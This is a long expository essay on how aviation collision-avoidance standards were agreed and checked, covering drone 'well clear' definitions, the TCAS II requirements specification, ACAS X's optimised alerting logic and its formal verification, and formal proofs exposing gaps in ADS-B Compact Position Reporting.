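The difficulty was that aircraft below 10,000 feet may generally pass each other with 500 feet of vertical separation. Cone, Wu and Lee's *Detect-and-Avoid Alerting Performance for High-Speed UAS and Non-Cooperative Aircraft* points out that a limit of 500 feet or more could trigger alerts, and responses from drone pilots, for traffic that was already properly separated. If a drone is flying level at 6,000 feet and a light aircraft approaches at 6,500, both pilots are following the rules, but under the 700-foot version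 the two aircraft are no longer well clear once the light aircraft comes near. They remain well clear throughout under the 450-foot version.

It is less certain who pressed for the change. *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Thipphavong, Cone and Lee, 2017) reports that the parties reached consensus after incorporating feedback from SC-228 and the FAA, but does not name anyone who objected to 700 feet. The panel's recommendation, as published in 2015, already had the lower figure.

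The 700-foot figure was kept as the threshold for the mildest of three alerts. Rorie, Monk and colleagues list all three in *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*:

| Alert | Vertical limit | Time before predicted violation | What the remote pilot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive ("Traffic, monitor") | 700 ft | 55 seconds | Hold course; no correction should be needed |
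| Corrective ("Traffic, avoid") | 450 ft | 55 seconds | Agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control |
| Warning ("Traffic, maneuver now") | 450 ft | 25 seconds | Manoeuvre, then inform air traffic control |

Chen, Gill and colleagues write in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft* that the preventive alert is mainly meant to stop the pilot from climbing or descending into an aircraft 450 to 700 feet above or below. The drone at 6,000 feet would therefore receive a "monitor" alert and carry on. This is a good compromise because the pilot learns about the traffic and nobody has to move out of its way.

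It did make the definition less compatible with TCAS, whose vertical limits are always larger than 450 feet. TCAS also takes into account how fast the aircraft are converging in altitude, while the well clear rule uses only their present difference in altitude. For example, an airliner at about 8,000 feet might be descending at 2,000 feet per minute towards a drone. TCAS looks 25 seconds ahead at that altitude, so if the two are also close horizontally, it can intervene when the airliner is still 833 feet above the drone, more than eleven seconds before the airliner reaches the 450-foot limit. Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, but note that the standard mostly covers airspace below 10,000 feet and that the alerting software may use larger volumes than the definition requires.

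### The pilots' objection

The argument at the meeting that announced the 700-foot version was about whether drones should also carry a collision avoidance system. Bridger Newman of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union, complained that a white paper on the committee's approach seemed to deal only with keeping aircraft well clear. ALPA wanted drones to carry a system with about the same safety margin as TCAS, and would not support standards without one. Jim Williams, who ran the FAA's drone office, replied that drones meeting the existing criteria for TCAS would have to carry it, but that the FAA did not plan to extend the requirement to all drones.

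Williams also called the wording of the white paper "unfortunate". George Ligler, the committee's co-chair, said that good people were reading it differently, and took on the job of sorting out the confusion. Another expert, whom Inside GNSS did not name, worried that SC-228 might write rules that conflicted with those of the RTCA committee already responsible for TCAS, and that the FAA would never adopt them.

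ALPA had reason to want to know what happens when a drone crosses the boundary the union was being asked to accept. Staying well clear is only the outer layer of protection, and even the panel's criterion allowed some violations to end in near collisions if nobody acted. The committee could have avoided some of this trouble by agreeing in writing which layers its standard would cover before announcing numbers for one of them.

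### What proof could and could not decide

Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, recalls that the panel had many stakeholders and several very different candidate definitions. At first, the panel compared them using experimental evidence, pilots' experience and other subjective measures. NASA's formal methods group then suggested properties that a good definition should have, and began using PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove or disprove that each candidate had them.

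One property was symmetry: both aircraft should always reach the same answer about whether they are well clear, so that neither carries more of the burden. Another was local convexity, which requires that two aircraft flying straight stop being well clear at most once, so that an alert cannot disappear and then come back. The period of violation should include the moment of closest approach, because otherwise an alert could end while the aircraft were still converging. Smaller limits should always produce a volume that fits inside the one produced by larger limits, so that alerts grow more serious in a sensible order.

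Plain tau failed the test of local convexity. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues give an example in *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models for the Integration of UAS*, with two aircraft flying at 150 and 350 knots on converging courses. Under a definition based on plain tau, the aircraft lose well clear after 91 seconds, regain it seven seconds later, and lose it again seven seconds after that. As they draw level, their closing speed falls towards zero, and dividing by it makes tau rise sharply just when they are closest. The researchers proved that modified tau never causes this problem as long as DMOD equals the limit on horizontal miss distance, which is why the definition uses 4,000 feet for both.

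These results were useful in a negotiation because a flickering alert is bad for everyone, whatever their commercial interests. But the proofs hold for any limits. A volume 700 feet high is as symmetric and locally convex as one 450 feet high, so no theorem could settle the argument over which limits to choose.

NASA also proved that if the alerting software used large enough limits, its volume would contain every situation in which TCAS intervenes, so the drone's system should always register the conflict first. In flight tests, TCAS sometimes intervened first. The proof was correct, but it assumed that both systems had the same position and velocity data, which was not true in flight. TCAS has to estimate the other aircraft's movement from transponder replies, and when the estimate is poor it may stop checking the horizontal miss distance.

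SC-228 included NASA's DAIDALUS software in its standard as the reference implementation. NASA proved that the underlying algorithm predicts a violation at a given moment if and only if one will occur, assuming that both aircraft fly straight. The proof covers a mathematical model that uses exact numbers, but the Java and C++ versions of the software use rounded ones, so NASA runs the same encounters through the model and the software and compares the results. It started with 95 deliberately difficult encounters from the panel's work, and the FAA and others added more.

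Simulation and expert review also caught a one-word error in a related rule. When a drone is very close to an aircraft with TCAS, the drone's own system should stop suggesting climbs and descents that might contradict the TCAS instruction. SC-228's preliminary draft applied this restriction only if the aircraft were converging in altitude *and* would pass within 800 feet vertically. TCAS can intervene if either kind of condition is true. Two aircraft flying level, 300 feet apart vertically, are not converging in altitude, so the draft restriction would not have applied to them. Thipphavong and colleagues tested the draft and two alternatives on 1.3 million simulated encounters, and SC-228 accepted a version that replaced "and" with "or".

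### Other aircraft, other numbers

Much of the 4,000-foot, 35-second volume exists to keep drones from setting off TCAS. That reason does not apply when a drone meets an older light aircraft or a glider that does not broadcast its position, because TCAS cannot detect aircraft without transponders. Smaller drones also could not carry the heavy radar. SC-228 therefore considered four smaller volumes for these encounters, all with the same 450-foot vertical limit.

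The table compares them with the original. Serres estimated what percentage of near collisions would remain if small, slow drones used a detect-and-avoid system with perfect sensors. Cone and colleagues calculated the average time between the first corrective alert and the loss of well clear for drones flying at up to 200 knots with a radar range of four nautical miles.

| Horizontal limit | Modified tau limit | Near collisions remaining | Average alert time |
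|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ft (original) | 35 s | 2.8% | 48.0 s |
| 2,500 ft | 25 s | 1.6% | 49.4 s |
| 2,200 ft | 0 s | 2.1% | 57.5 s |
| 2,000 ft | 15 s | 2.1% | 51.9 s |
| 1,500 ft | 15 s | 2.8% | 49.3 s |

The differences in near collisions were not statistically significant, so the largest volume was not measurably safer in this comparison. The alert times did differ, and with the short-range radar only the 2,200-foot option reached the 55-second average that SC-228's standard called for. The committee chose that option, which has no time limit to calculate and is simply a cylinder around the drone, 2,200 feet in radius and extending 450 feet above and below it.

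An aircraft 3,000 feet away at the same altitude and closing on the drone violates well clear if it has a transponder but not if it lacks one, even though aircraft without transponders are harder to detect. This makes sense only because the larger distance, used for aircraft with transponders, reflects more than collision risk.

The original volume may have made pilots less safe near airports. Aircraft in a normal landing circuit can pass within 4,000 feet of each other. When Rorie and colleagues had 18 pilots fly simulated approaches, 326 of the 536 aircraft that set off alerts were ordinary traffic and not part of a planned conflict. The pilots struggled to tell which alerts mattered and often hesitated. They lost well clear with 37% of the aircraft that triggered a corrective or warning alert, compared with about 3% in earlier research. NASA then tested two definitions designed for airports,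 and Monk, Brandt and colleagues (2018) presented that work to SC-228 in *Terminal Operations HITL 1B Primary Results*.

For drones of up to 55 pounds, which usually fly below 400 feet, the research panel proposed separations of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. AOPA, the association of private aircraft owners and pilots, reported that the researchers collected GPS logs from crop-spraying aircraft, because radar covers such low altitudes poorly, and combined them with drone data in millions of simulated encounters. Dallas Brooks, who presented the results, compared the remaining risk to that of a nuclear power plant, though the collision estimates still needed validation. No regulation yet contained the figures, but the law firm K&L Gates, in *Safe Separation*, described them as an objective benchmark for operators trying to meet their duty of care, which suggests that numbers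 can start to influence what counts as careful flying before a regulator adopts them.

### The rules in 2026

SC-228 is still extending its detect-and-avoid standard. Its work programme, which RTCA (2026) issued in March, includes air taxis, drones moving on airport surfaces, and smaller drones that fly slowly and close to the ground. The committee planned to publish the next edition in December 2026.

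The FAA has proposed new rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The most disputed part, on right of way, would give drones priority over aircraft without ADS-B Out, the equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position. Whoever must give way has the duty to stay well clear, so the pilot of a glider without that equipment would have to avoid a drone that may be very hard to see.

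Thousands of people and organisations commented by the 6 October 2025 deadline, and many objected to this change. On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for 14 days to ask how drones and crewed aircraft should make themselves electronically visible to each other, according to Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch*. Drone operators, balloonists, paraglider pilots and equipment makers all responded. Much of their disagreement was about who should have to buy the equipment, which cannot be resolved by setting a separation distance.

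## Agreeing on rules or agreeing on goals: two generations of aircraft collision avoidance

Drone designers had to work around TCAS II because airliners already carried it and its rules were fixed. Engineers had written those rules by hand over many years, and a committee later agreed on a formal specification of them. For ACAS X, the intended replacement, the FAA and its partners agreed on what the system should achieve and how heavily each kind of bad outcome should count, and a computer then worked out the rules from those decisions.

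### The rules inside TCAS II

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS II turns transponder replies into instructions for pilots. The system extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines to estimate when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both the time and the distance are small, it issues an instruction called a resolution advisory, such as "climb". To choose the direction, it simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the one that leaves more distance between the aircraft. It then picks the lowest rate of climb or descent that leaves enough distance.

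The rest of the logic is mostly exceptions for poor sensor readings, pilots who respond slowly, several intruders at once, and advisories that need strengthening, weakening or reversing halfway through.

From 1983 the official description of the collision avoidance system was a standard written partly in English and partly in pseudocode, a simplified programming language. The FAA and industry had extensively revised it six times by 1992. It specified which flags to set and in what order, but nobody had written a separate statement of what the system had to do, which made certification difficult. In 1990 a committee of industry and government experts began to write one in ordinary English, while Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, started a formal version as a research experiment. The committee eventually abandoned its English version and adopted the formal one as the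 official specification, as Leveson and colleagues recount.

### A notation that pilots could correct

The group called its notation RSML, for Requirements State Machine Language. It combines diagrams with tables.

The diagrams show the states that the system and the surrounding traffic can be in. For example, TCAS II classifies every aircraft it tracks as a threat, a potential threat, proximate traffic or other traffic. The diagram shows these four states once, with a note that there are 30 copies, one for each aircraft the system can track. The classifications of 30 aircraft can combine in 4³⁰ ways, or about a billion billion. The group estimated that the whole system had at least 10⁴⁰ states, but the diagrams showed only about a hundred and fitted on five pages.

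The tables specify when the system moves from one state to another. The researchers first wrote these conditions in predicate calculus, the standard notation of mathematical logic, because they were used to it. Their reviewers told them to use something else. Replacing the logical terms with English phrases made little difference, because the conditions were just as complicated. The researchers then tried what they called AND/OR tables, and some of the engineers said they liked the format because it resembled the logic tables they already used.

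Here is a simplified version of the table used to decide whether another aircraft is a potential threat. It leaves out a check that the other aircraft is airborne.

| Condition | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft passes the range test | T | T |
| The other aircraft reports its altitude | T | F |
| The other aircraft passes the altitude test | T | · |
| Own aircraft is at 15,500 feet or higher | · | F |

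T means that the condition must be true, F that it must be false, and a dot that it doesn't matter. Every entry in a column must hold, but one column is enough. If R, A, H and B stand for the four conditions from top to bottom, the table means

(R and A and H) or (R and not A and not B).

Suppose an airliner at 12,000 feet meets a light aircraft that passes the range test but does not report its altitude. Case 1 fails without an altitude report, but case 2 holds, so the light aircraft is a potential threat. If the airliner were at 18,000 feet, case 2 would also fail, and TCAS II would not treat the light aircraft as a potential threat. A pilot can check this without knowing any logic, and can also question the dots, for instance by asking why the airliner's own altitude makes no difference in case 1. Leveson and colleagues found that experts noticed omissions when they had to consider each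 dot.

FAA staff, aircraft manufacturers, makers of TCAS equipment, airline representatives and pilots reviewed drafts, and most of them were not software engineers. After a ten-minute introduction to the notation, they quickly found errors in the researchers' first version. The researchers had already found some errors themselves while looking for a better notation than predicate calculus, in which those errors had not been obvious. This is good evidence that experts can read such tables, but weaker evidence that they catch most of the errors. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had yet tested experimentally whether a familiar-looking notation reduces errors.

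### Reasons that nobody had written down

The researchers had to work backwards from about 300 pages of pseudocode, and some parts that existed only in English, to write their specification of the collision avoidance logic. Each entry cited the matching pseudocode so that an independent team could compare the two. The team found many discrepancies that led to no change, because they reflected quirks in the pseudocode rather than requirements of the system.

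Sometimes nobody could tell a quirk from a requirement, because the pseudocode showed what the system did but not why. Nobody had recorded the decisions and the reasons for them during 15 years of development, so the people responsible for TCAS II were trying to reconstruct the reasons from old memos and colleagues' memories. The 15,500-foot limit is a small example, since the specification's entry for that table restates the rule in English and gives the pseudocode reference but does not explain the figure.

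The committee could not simply replace bad rules with better ones. Airlines were already flying with units that the FAA had certified against the pseudocode, so the specification had to match those units. The researchers built a simple model and then had to complicate it, in some places just to reproduce errors or poor decisions in the pseudocode.

Any body that formalises an existing standard runs the risk that readers may take the result for a considered agreement when part of it faithfully copies old mistakes. RSML had an optional comment field, which the researchers sometimes used to explain a decision. A committee starting from scratch should make that field compulsory. Eighteen years later, Kochenderfer (2010) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory was still describing the TCAS logic as full of hand-tuned parameters and "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost".

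### What automatic checks found in the rules

A computer can search explicit rules for gaps and contradictions. Wherever the specification branches, exactly one branch should apply for every possible input. The rules have a gap if no branch applies and a contradiction if two do.

Researchers built a tool to look for such faults and ran it on the TCAS II specification. It handled the document's size well, and the early results were encouraging. On the most complex parts, however, it sometimes reported an overwhelming number of false errors, and some of the real ones were unexpectedly hard to fix. Other researchers translated the specification for a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. There were so many possible states that much of the work went into representing them compactly enough for the computer to search.

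The notation itself also caused mistakes. RSML used internal signals, called events, to set the order in which the parts of the specification took effect. A change in one part triggered an event, which triggered a change in another part. Leveson's group had admitted that the overall sequence was hard to follow, and the FAA's deadlines had forced the group to deliver sections before it was satisfied with the notation. Miller, Tribble and colleagues report in *Proving the Shalls* that events were the most common source of errors in the TCAS II specification. Researchers at the University of Minnesota therefore designed a version of the language without events.

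Miller and colleagues used the new version to model part of a flight guidance system, which calculates the steering commands for an autopilot. They took several hundred English requirements containing the word "shall", translated each one by hand into a formal property, and proved that the model satisfied them. In the process, they found many errors in both the English requirements and the model. The system was a realistic research example, not a product, but the result suggests that translating a requirement tests the requirement as well as the design.

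### Why the FAA wanted a different kind of agreement

The TCAS II specification did include goals, written in English near the front, but Leveson and colleagues noted how awkward they were to state. A committee cannot require a system to eliminate near misses, because no system can. If it asks for the number to be minimised, nobody can tell whether that has happened. It can ask for a reduction, which people can at least measure in principle.

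ACAS X starts from that last idea. Its main safety measure is the risk ratio, defined as

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it.

As in the drone research, a near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) gives two reasons for abandoning hand-written rules: they took too much labour to revise, and they produced too many unnecessary alerts. TCAS version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. More than 80% of the alerts recorded in busy US airspace came during normal operations, and 51% came from aircraft legally passing 500 feet apart vertically in good visibility. With more traffic flying closer together,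 TCAS II would interrupt pilots too often to be useful.

### How a cost becomes a rule

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. A state describes where the aircraft are and how they are moving. The available actions are to issue one of the advisories or none. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of each possible state one second later. It allows for pilots who respond early or late, because pilots in recorded data do not all react in exactly five seconds.

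The designers then assign a very large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to an alert. They also penalize reversing an advisory from "climb" to "descend" and demanding a steeper climb. A small reward for ending an alert discourages needlessly long alerts.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a rule. Suppose a near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 100. In one situation, the chance of a near collision is 3% if the system stays silent and 0.5% if it tells the pilot to climb. The expected penalty is 0.03 × 10,000 = 300 for silence and 100 + 0.005 × 10,000 = 150 for the alert, so the system should alert. In a milder situation, the chances are 0.8% and 0.1%. The expected penalty is then 80 for silence and 110 for the alert, so the system should stay silent.

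With these costs, an alert is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. If pilots complain about nuisance alerts and the designers raise the cost of an alert to 300, the threshold rises to three points. In the first situation, alerting would then cost 350 and staying silent would cost 300, so the pilot would get no warning of a 3% risk.

The real calculation also has to consider what the system could do a second later. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, then

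J(s) = the minimum, over all actions a, of c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′),

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, s′ is a possible next state, P is its probability, and the sum covers all possible next states. The computer starts at the moment of potential collision, where it knows the costs, and works backwards one second at a time. This is called dynamic programming. In the version that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe, there were up to ten million states, but an ordinary desktop computer needed only about ten minutes. The result was a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X looks up the best action in the table every second, giving weight to each position the other aircraft might be in.

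Some of the computer's rules surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude, TCAS II alerts immediately. In a simplified version of the ACAS X logic, the best action was sometimes to wait, because a moment later it might be clear which aircraft would be higher. An immediate instruction had a fair chance of being wrong, and the system would then have had to reverse it.

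### Nine rounds of tuning

Experts from several organisations, including the FAA and Lincoln Laboratory, judged the results on safety, disruption to normal traffic, and whether pilots were likely to trust the advice. ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS II on every measure. After each round, the experts ranked the behaviours they wanted changed, and the engineers looked for the costs that caused them.

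The team assessed safety by running millions of simulated encounters generated from nine months of US radar data. It assessed the other measures by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. The experts also examined hundreds of encounters individually and flew some in a simulator.

The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS II. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. Nobody had asked for this behavior, but the cost assigned to reversals was too low to prevent it. The engineers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite, which prohibited it. This restored a rule from TCAS II, which already limited reversals of this kind to one.

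Another complaint took longer to fix. Although the first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS II, they issued more of the disruptive ones that tell a pilot to climb or descend. The engineers added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. The system then favoured instructions such as "level off", which pilots often intend to do anyway.

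Holland and colleagues compare the two systems in an encounter between a descending airliner and a climbing light aircraft whose pilots plan to level off 500 feet apart. TCAS II tells the airliner's crew to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then to climb, then to level off. ACAS X alerts slightly later and tells the crew to level off.

The table shows the results after the ninth round, which the team reached in fifteen months.

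| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS II |
|---|---|
| Risk of near mid-air collision | 59% lower |
| All alerts | 59% fewer |
| Disruptive climb and descend alerts | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% fewer |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Advisories strengthened partway through | 6% more |

Elsewhere in the same paper, Holland and colleagues put the reductions at 50% for all alerts and 68% for reversals. Strengthened advisories increased because ACAS X is designed to give the gentlest adequate instruction first and strengthen it only if necessary.

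The risk ratio was 3.6% for TCAS II and 1.5% for ACAS X. Out of 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system, about 36 would remain with TCAS II and 15 with ACAS X. These figures depend heavily on the simulation. A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues had reported a risk ratio of about 9% for TCAS II. The comparison between the systems is more reliable than either figure alone because both were tested on identical encounters, and ACAS X performed much better in both years. But the FAA had yet to fly ACAS X against real aircraft, and the experts had tuned it on many of the same encounters that they used to score it.

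### Proving some of the advice safe

Nobody can review the finished table the way pilots reviewed the TCAS II tables. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examined a version whose table had two parts, one with 698,819 points and the other with 38,053,125. The system estimated values between the points. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) puts the number of cases in one version at half a trillion or more.

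The researchers, who worked with the ACAS X developers, therefore started with the physics and turned to the table last. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near mid-air collision.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same altitude, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If she responds at once with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, she reaches that speed in 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. She needs to gain a little over 100 feet, and the other 61 take about 2.4 more seconds. The advice is safe only if the aircraft are more than about five and a half seconds from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If she flies level for five seconds before responding, that minimum rises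 to about ten and a half seconds. The researchers' full model is stricter because it allows for the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay.

They wrote each region in two ways. One formula states directly that the aircraft will never be too close, so a person can see that it means what it should. The other is a set of inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly. They proved that the two are equivalent. They also used a program called KeYmaera to prove that no near mid-air collision can occur as long as ACAS X issues only advisories that are within their safe regions and the pilot follows them. The proof does not depend on particular values for speed or acceleration, so it can be reused when the developers produce a new table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) discusses the same pair of formulas in research on keeping proofs valid when engineers rewrite a model.

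The last step compared the safe regions with the advice in the actual table. Much of what the proof covers is ordinary flight, since it assumes that neither aircraft turns and that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. It also assumes that ACAS X has exact values for every position and speed. The comparison left out adjustments that the system makes in flight, such as those for aircraft close to the ground.

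Some parts of the table were provably safe. In others, a pilot who followed the advice could have a near mid-air collision, and the researchers reported these cases to the developers. Not all of them were mistakes, because the first analysis rejected any advisory that would be unsafe if followed forever. For example, a pilot who stays level is obeying "do not climb", but if another aircraft is flying level 80 feet above her, that advice alone will not keep them apart. ACAS X might still strengthen it to "descend" in time.

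Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, relaxed the test to accept advice that a later advisory could correct. They still found conflicts between their theorem and the table, including unexpected behaviour that they considered highly relevant. The developers wanted to know about these conflicts because the optimisation may have traded some safety for fewer interruptions in those cases. A pilot can examine a particular encounter and reject that trade-off, even though the optimisation's weights set it for all encounters at once.

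This kind of checking takes a lot of human work. The ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive the second kind of formula automatically. The 2021 paper extends the proofs to cases where the two pilots decide independently.

### Where the disagreements go

With explicit rules, each party can see what it is agreeing to. A pilot can object to a single table entry, a manufacturer knows what to build, and an investigator can trace a bad instruction to a particular line. But nobody could have worked out from the TCAS II tables how often the system would alert crews over New York, and people learned that only by monitoring it in service.

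Members may also agree on a rule for different reasons without realising it. One might accept the 15,500-foot limit because of how transponders work, and another because it reduces the number of alerts. They would discover the difference only when somebody proposed changing the limit, and by then the reasons might be lost. ACAS X is better in this respect because its designers can change a cost or an assumption, rerun the optimisation and see which advisories change.

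Parties to a goal-based agreement can argue about performance directly, and the results for ACAS X were much better. They can also change their minds more easily, though it would be unfair to compare its fifteen months of tuning with the six years for TCAS 7.1, because ACAS X still had to go through standardisation and certification. But they may approve a set of weights without realising what it implies. A committee might well vote to triple the penalty for a nuisance alert, for example, without realising that this could leave a pilot with no warning of a 3% risk. Few people would vote for that outcome directly.

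Whoever chooses the simulated encounters has as much influence as whoever chooses the costs. In 2012 ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS II for aircraft approaching parallel runways, because the designers had not included such approaches in the model. An airport with parallel runways would have had good reason to object, even though alerts had fallen by 40% overall. The developers later made a separate table for these approaches.

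Averages can hide smaller differences too. In the 2013 results, alerts fell by 82% in Class A airspace, where airliners cruise, but by only 25% in Class D, around smaller airports with control towers. The risk ratio also combines near collisions that the system fails to prevent with those it causes. ACAS X halved the number caused by the system, but these made up more than half of the near collisions that remained. The team counted the ones the system caused separately and gave them more attention, which seems right, since passengers would probably find a collision harder to accept if a safety device caused it.

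RTCA and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, were due to start formal standards work on ACAS X in October 2013, after these nine rounds. The FAA's programme had briefed RTCA in detail, but committee members who joined then would have received costs that others had already negotiated. Ideally, the people who will vote on a standard should help choose the measures and test cases before tuning starts.

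For a system with as much data as this one, it is probably better to start by agreeing on goals, as long as the parties also keep a short list of explicit rules against behavior that good average performance could not justify. ACAS X has similar safeguards in its ban on second reversals and its comparison with proven safe regions. Before the parties settle the numerical penalties, they should see what those penalties imply in a few dozen specific encounters, chosen by the people most likely to object. Where nobody has realistic data on outcomes, simulated scores will mean little, and a committee would do better to write rules that its experts can read.

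### Both systems in 2026

The FAA has required TCAS II on airliners with more than 30 seats since December 1993 (Chludzinski, 1999), and large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry it. According to a 2024 FAA presentation cited by the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the risk of mid-air collision has fallen by 90% since the requirement, partly because of the technology.

ACAS X has become a family of systems that share a method but are each tuned for a different kind of aircraft. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, lists versions for airliners, large drones, small drones, and helicopters and air taxis.

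On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In its final report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X compulsory. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB* that by September 2026 the board had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable. In December, 47 of the board's 50 recommendations from the accident were still open.

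*Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that House and Senate negotiators agreed in December to require ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's position broadcasts, by the end of 2031. The requirement would cover every aircraft that must already broadcast its own position, including military ones. ACAS X can use these broadcasts to choose an advisory, whereas TCAS II uses them at most to help track traffic and returns to its own transponder signals well before giving the pilot any instruction.

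## Finding gaps in an agreed standard by formal proof

ADS-B receivers have to work out another aircraft's position from a very short message. RTCA and EUROCAE had already published a standard method for this when NASA researchers tried to prove that it worked and found that the published conditions were slightly too loose. Researchers working with the FDA applied similar tools to safety requirements for drug pumps and also found gaps, but pump manufacturers never had to adopt the result.

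### Fitting a position into 35 bits

An ADS-B message has 112 bits, and only 35 of them are available for latitude and longitude. One of those marks the type of message, which leaves 17 for each coordinate, enough for 131,072 values. Spreading those values evenly around the globe would give positions accurate to no better than 300 metres, according to *A Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, by Dutle, Moscato and colleagues. The standard method, Compact Position Reporting (CPR), is accurate to about 5 metres because it leaves out the part of the position that hardly changes from one message to the next.

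For latitude, CPR divides the 360-degree circle into 60 zones of 6 degrees, each about 360 nautical miles long, and divides each zone into 131,072 strips called bins. The aircraft broadcasts its bin number but not its zone number, so the receiver has to work out the zone, like someone who is told that it is 45 minutes past the hour but not which hour.

Suppose an aircraft is at 40.5 degrees north. It is three-quarters of the way through the zone that starts at 36 degrees, so it broadcasts bin 98,304. A receiver can tell from this that the aircraft is 4.5 degrees north of the southern edge of some zone, perhaps at 34.5, 40.5 or 46.5 degrees.

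In local decoding, the receiver already has an approximate position for the aircraft and picks the candidate nearest to it. For example, an aircraft last seen at 40.4 degrees must now be at 40.5.

A receiver with no earlier position uses global decoding, which needs two messages. Aircraft send a mix of "even" messages, based on 60 zones, and "odd" messages, based on 59 slightly larger ones. At 40.5 degrees, the aircraft is 0.75 of the way through its even zone and 0.6375 of the way through its odd zone. The receiver calculates

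59 × 0.75 − 60 × 0.6375 = 44.25 − 38.25 = 6.

The aircraft is therefore in zone 6, counting from zero at the equator, and its latitude is 6 × 6 + 4.5 = 40.5 degrees. This works because each odd zone is about 0.1 degrees longer than an even one, so the gap between the two sets of boundaries grows by that amount with every zone. Real messages contain whole bin numbers, so the receiver has to round the answer to the nearest whole zone. Longitude works in much the same way, but with fewer zones near the poles.

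### A gap of two and a half metres

According to Dutle, pilots and manufacturers had reported that CPR sometimes gave the wrong position for an aircraft, and an FAA official suggested that NASA's formal methods team investigate. The team wrote the algorithm in PVS, the proof checker NASA had used on the drone definitions, and then tried to prove that decoding always recovers the original position to within half a bin, or about 2.5 metres.

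For local decoding, the standard required the known position to be within half a zone of the aircraft, which is 3 degrees of latitude. This requirement was slightly too weak. A band one zone long around the known position contains each bin number only once, but the message identifies the centre of the aircraft's bin, not the aircraft's exact position. The centre can be just outside the band when the aircraft is just inside it.

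Dutle and colleagues give a pair of latitudes that decode wrongly, and the same fault occurs with rounder numbers. Suppose the aircraft is at 5.99998 degrees and the receiver's known position is 2.99999 degrees. They are 2.99999 degrees apart, which the standard allowed. The nearest bin centre to the aircraft is at exactly 6 degrees, where a new zone starts, so the aircraft broadcasts bin 0. The receiver can decode this as either 0 or 6 degrees. Its known position is closer to 0 degrees (2.99999 degrees away) than to 6 degrees (3.00001 degrees away), so it puts the aircraft on the equator, 360 nautical miles from its true position.

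The researchers discovered cases like this while building the proof. They then proved that local decoding always works if the limit is half a zone minus half a bin. Global decoding had a similar fault. It required the positions from which the aircraft sent the two messages to be within about 3 nautical miles of each other, and reducing that limit by one odd bin, about 5 metres, was enough to guarantee the right answer. The proofs were long, and the longitude part of the global one alone took 763 commands.

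Ordinary testing would probably have missed the local fault, because fewer than one in 130,000 tests at random distances within the permitted half-zone would have exposed it. Such a rare fault probably caused few of the errors that pilots had noticed. The global fault was also unlikely to affect an airliner. The standard allowed at most ten seconds between the two messages, and an airliner flying at 500 knots covers only 1.4 nautical miles in that time.

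Dutle and colleagues also proposed an alternative to the ten-second limit, in which the receiver waits for three alternating messages and checks that the first and last bin numbers are close together. This would allow longer gaps between messages from slow aircraft and let CPR work for hypersonic ones.

### Errors from rounding

The proofs assumed exact arithmetic, as with NASA's drone software, but real equipment rounds its numbers. CPR repeatedly drops the fraction from a result, which can turn a tiny rounding error into a large one. If the exact value is 1 but the computer has stored 0.999999, dropping the fraction gives 0. *A Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm* (Titolo, Moscato and colleagues) describes an aircraft at 77.368 degrees south and 180 degrees of longitude. A straightforward program using single precision, which keeps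 about seven significant digits, misplaced it by roughly 1,500 nautical miles.

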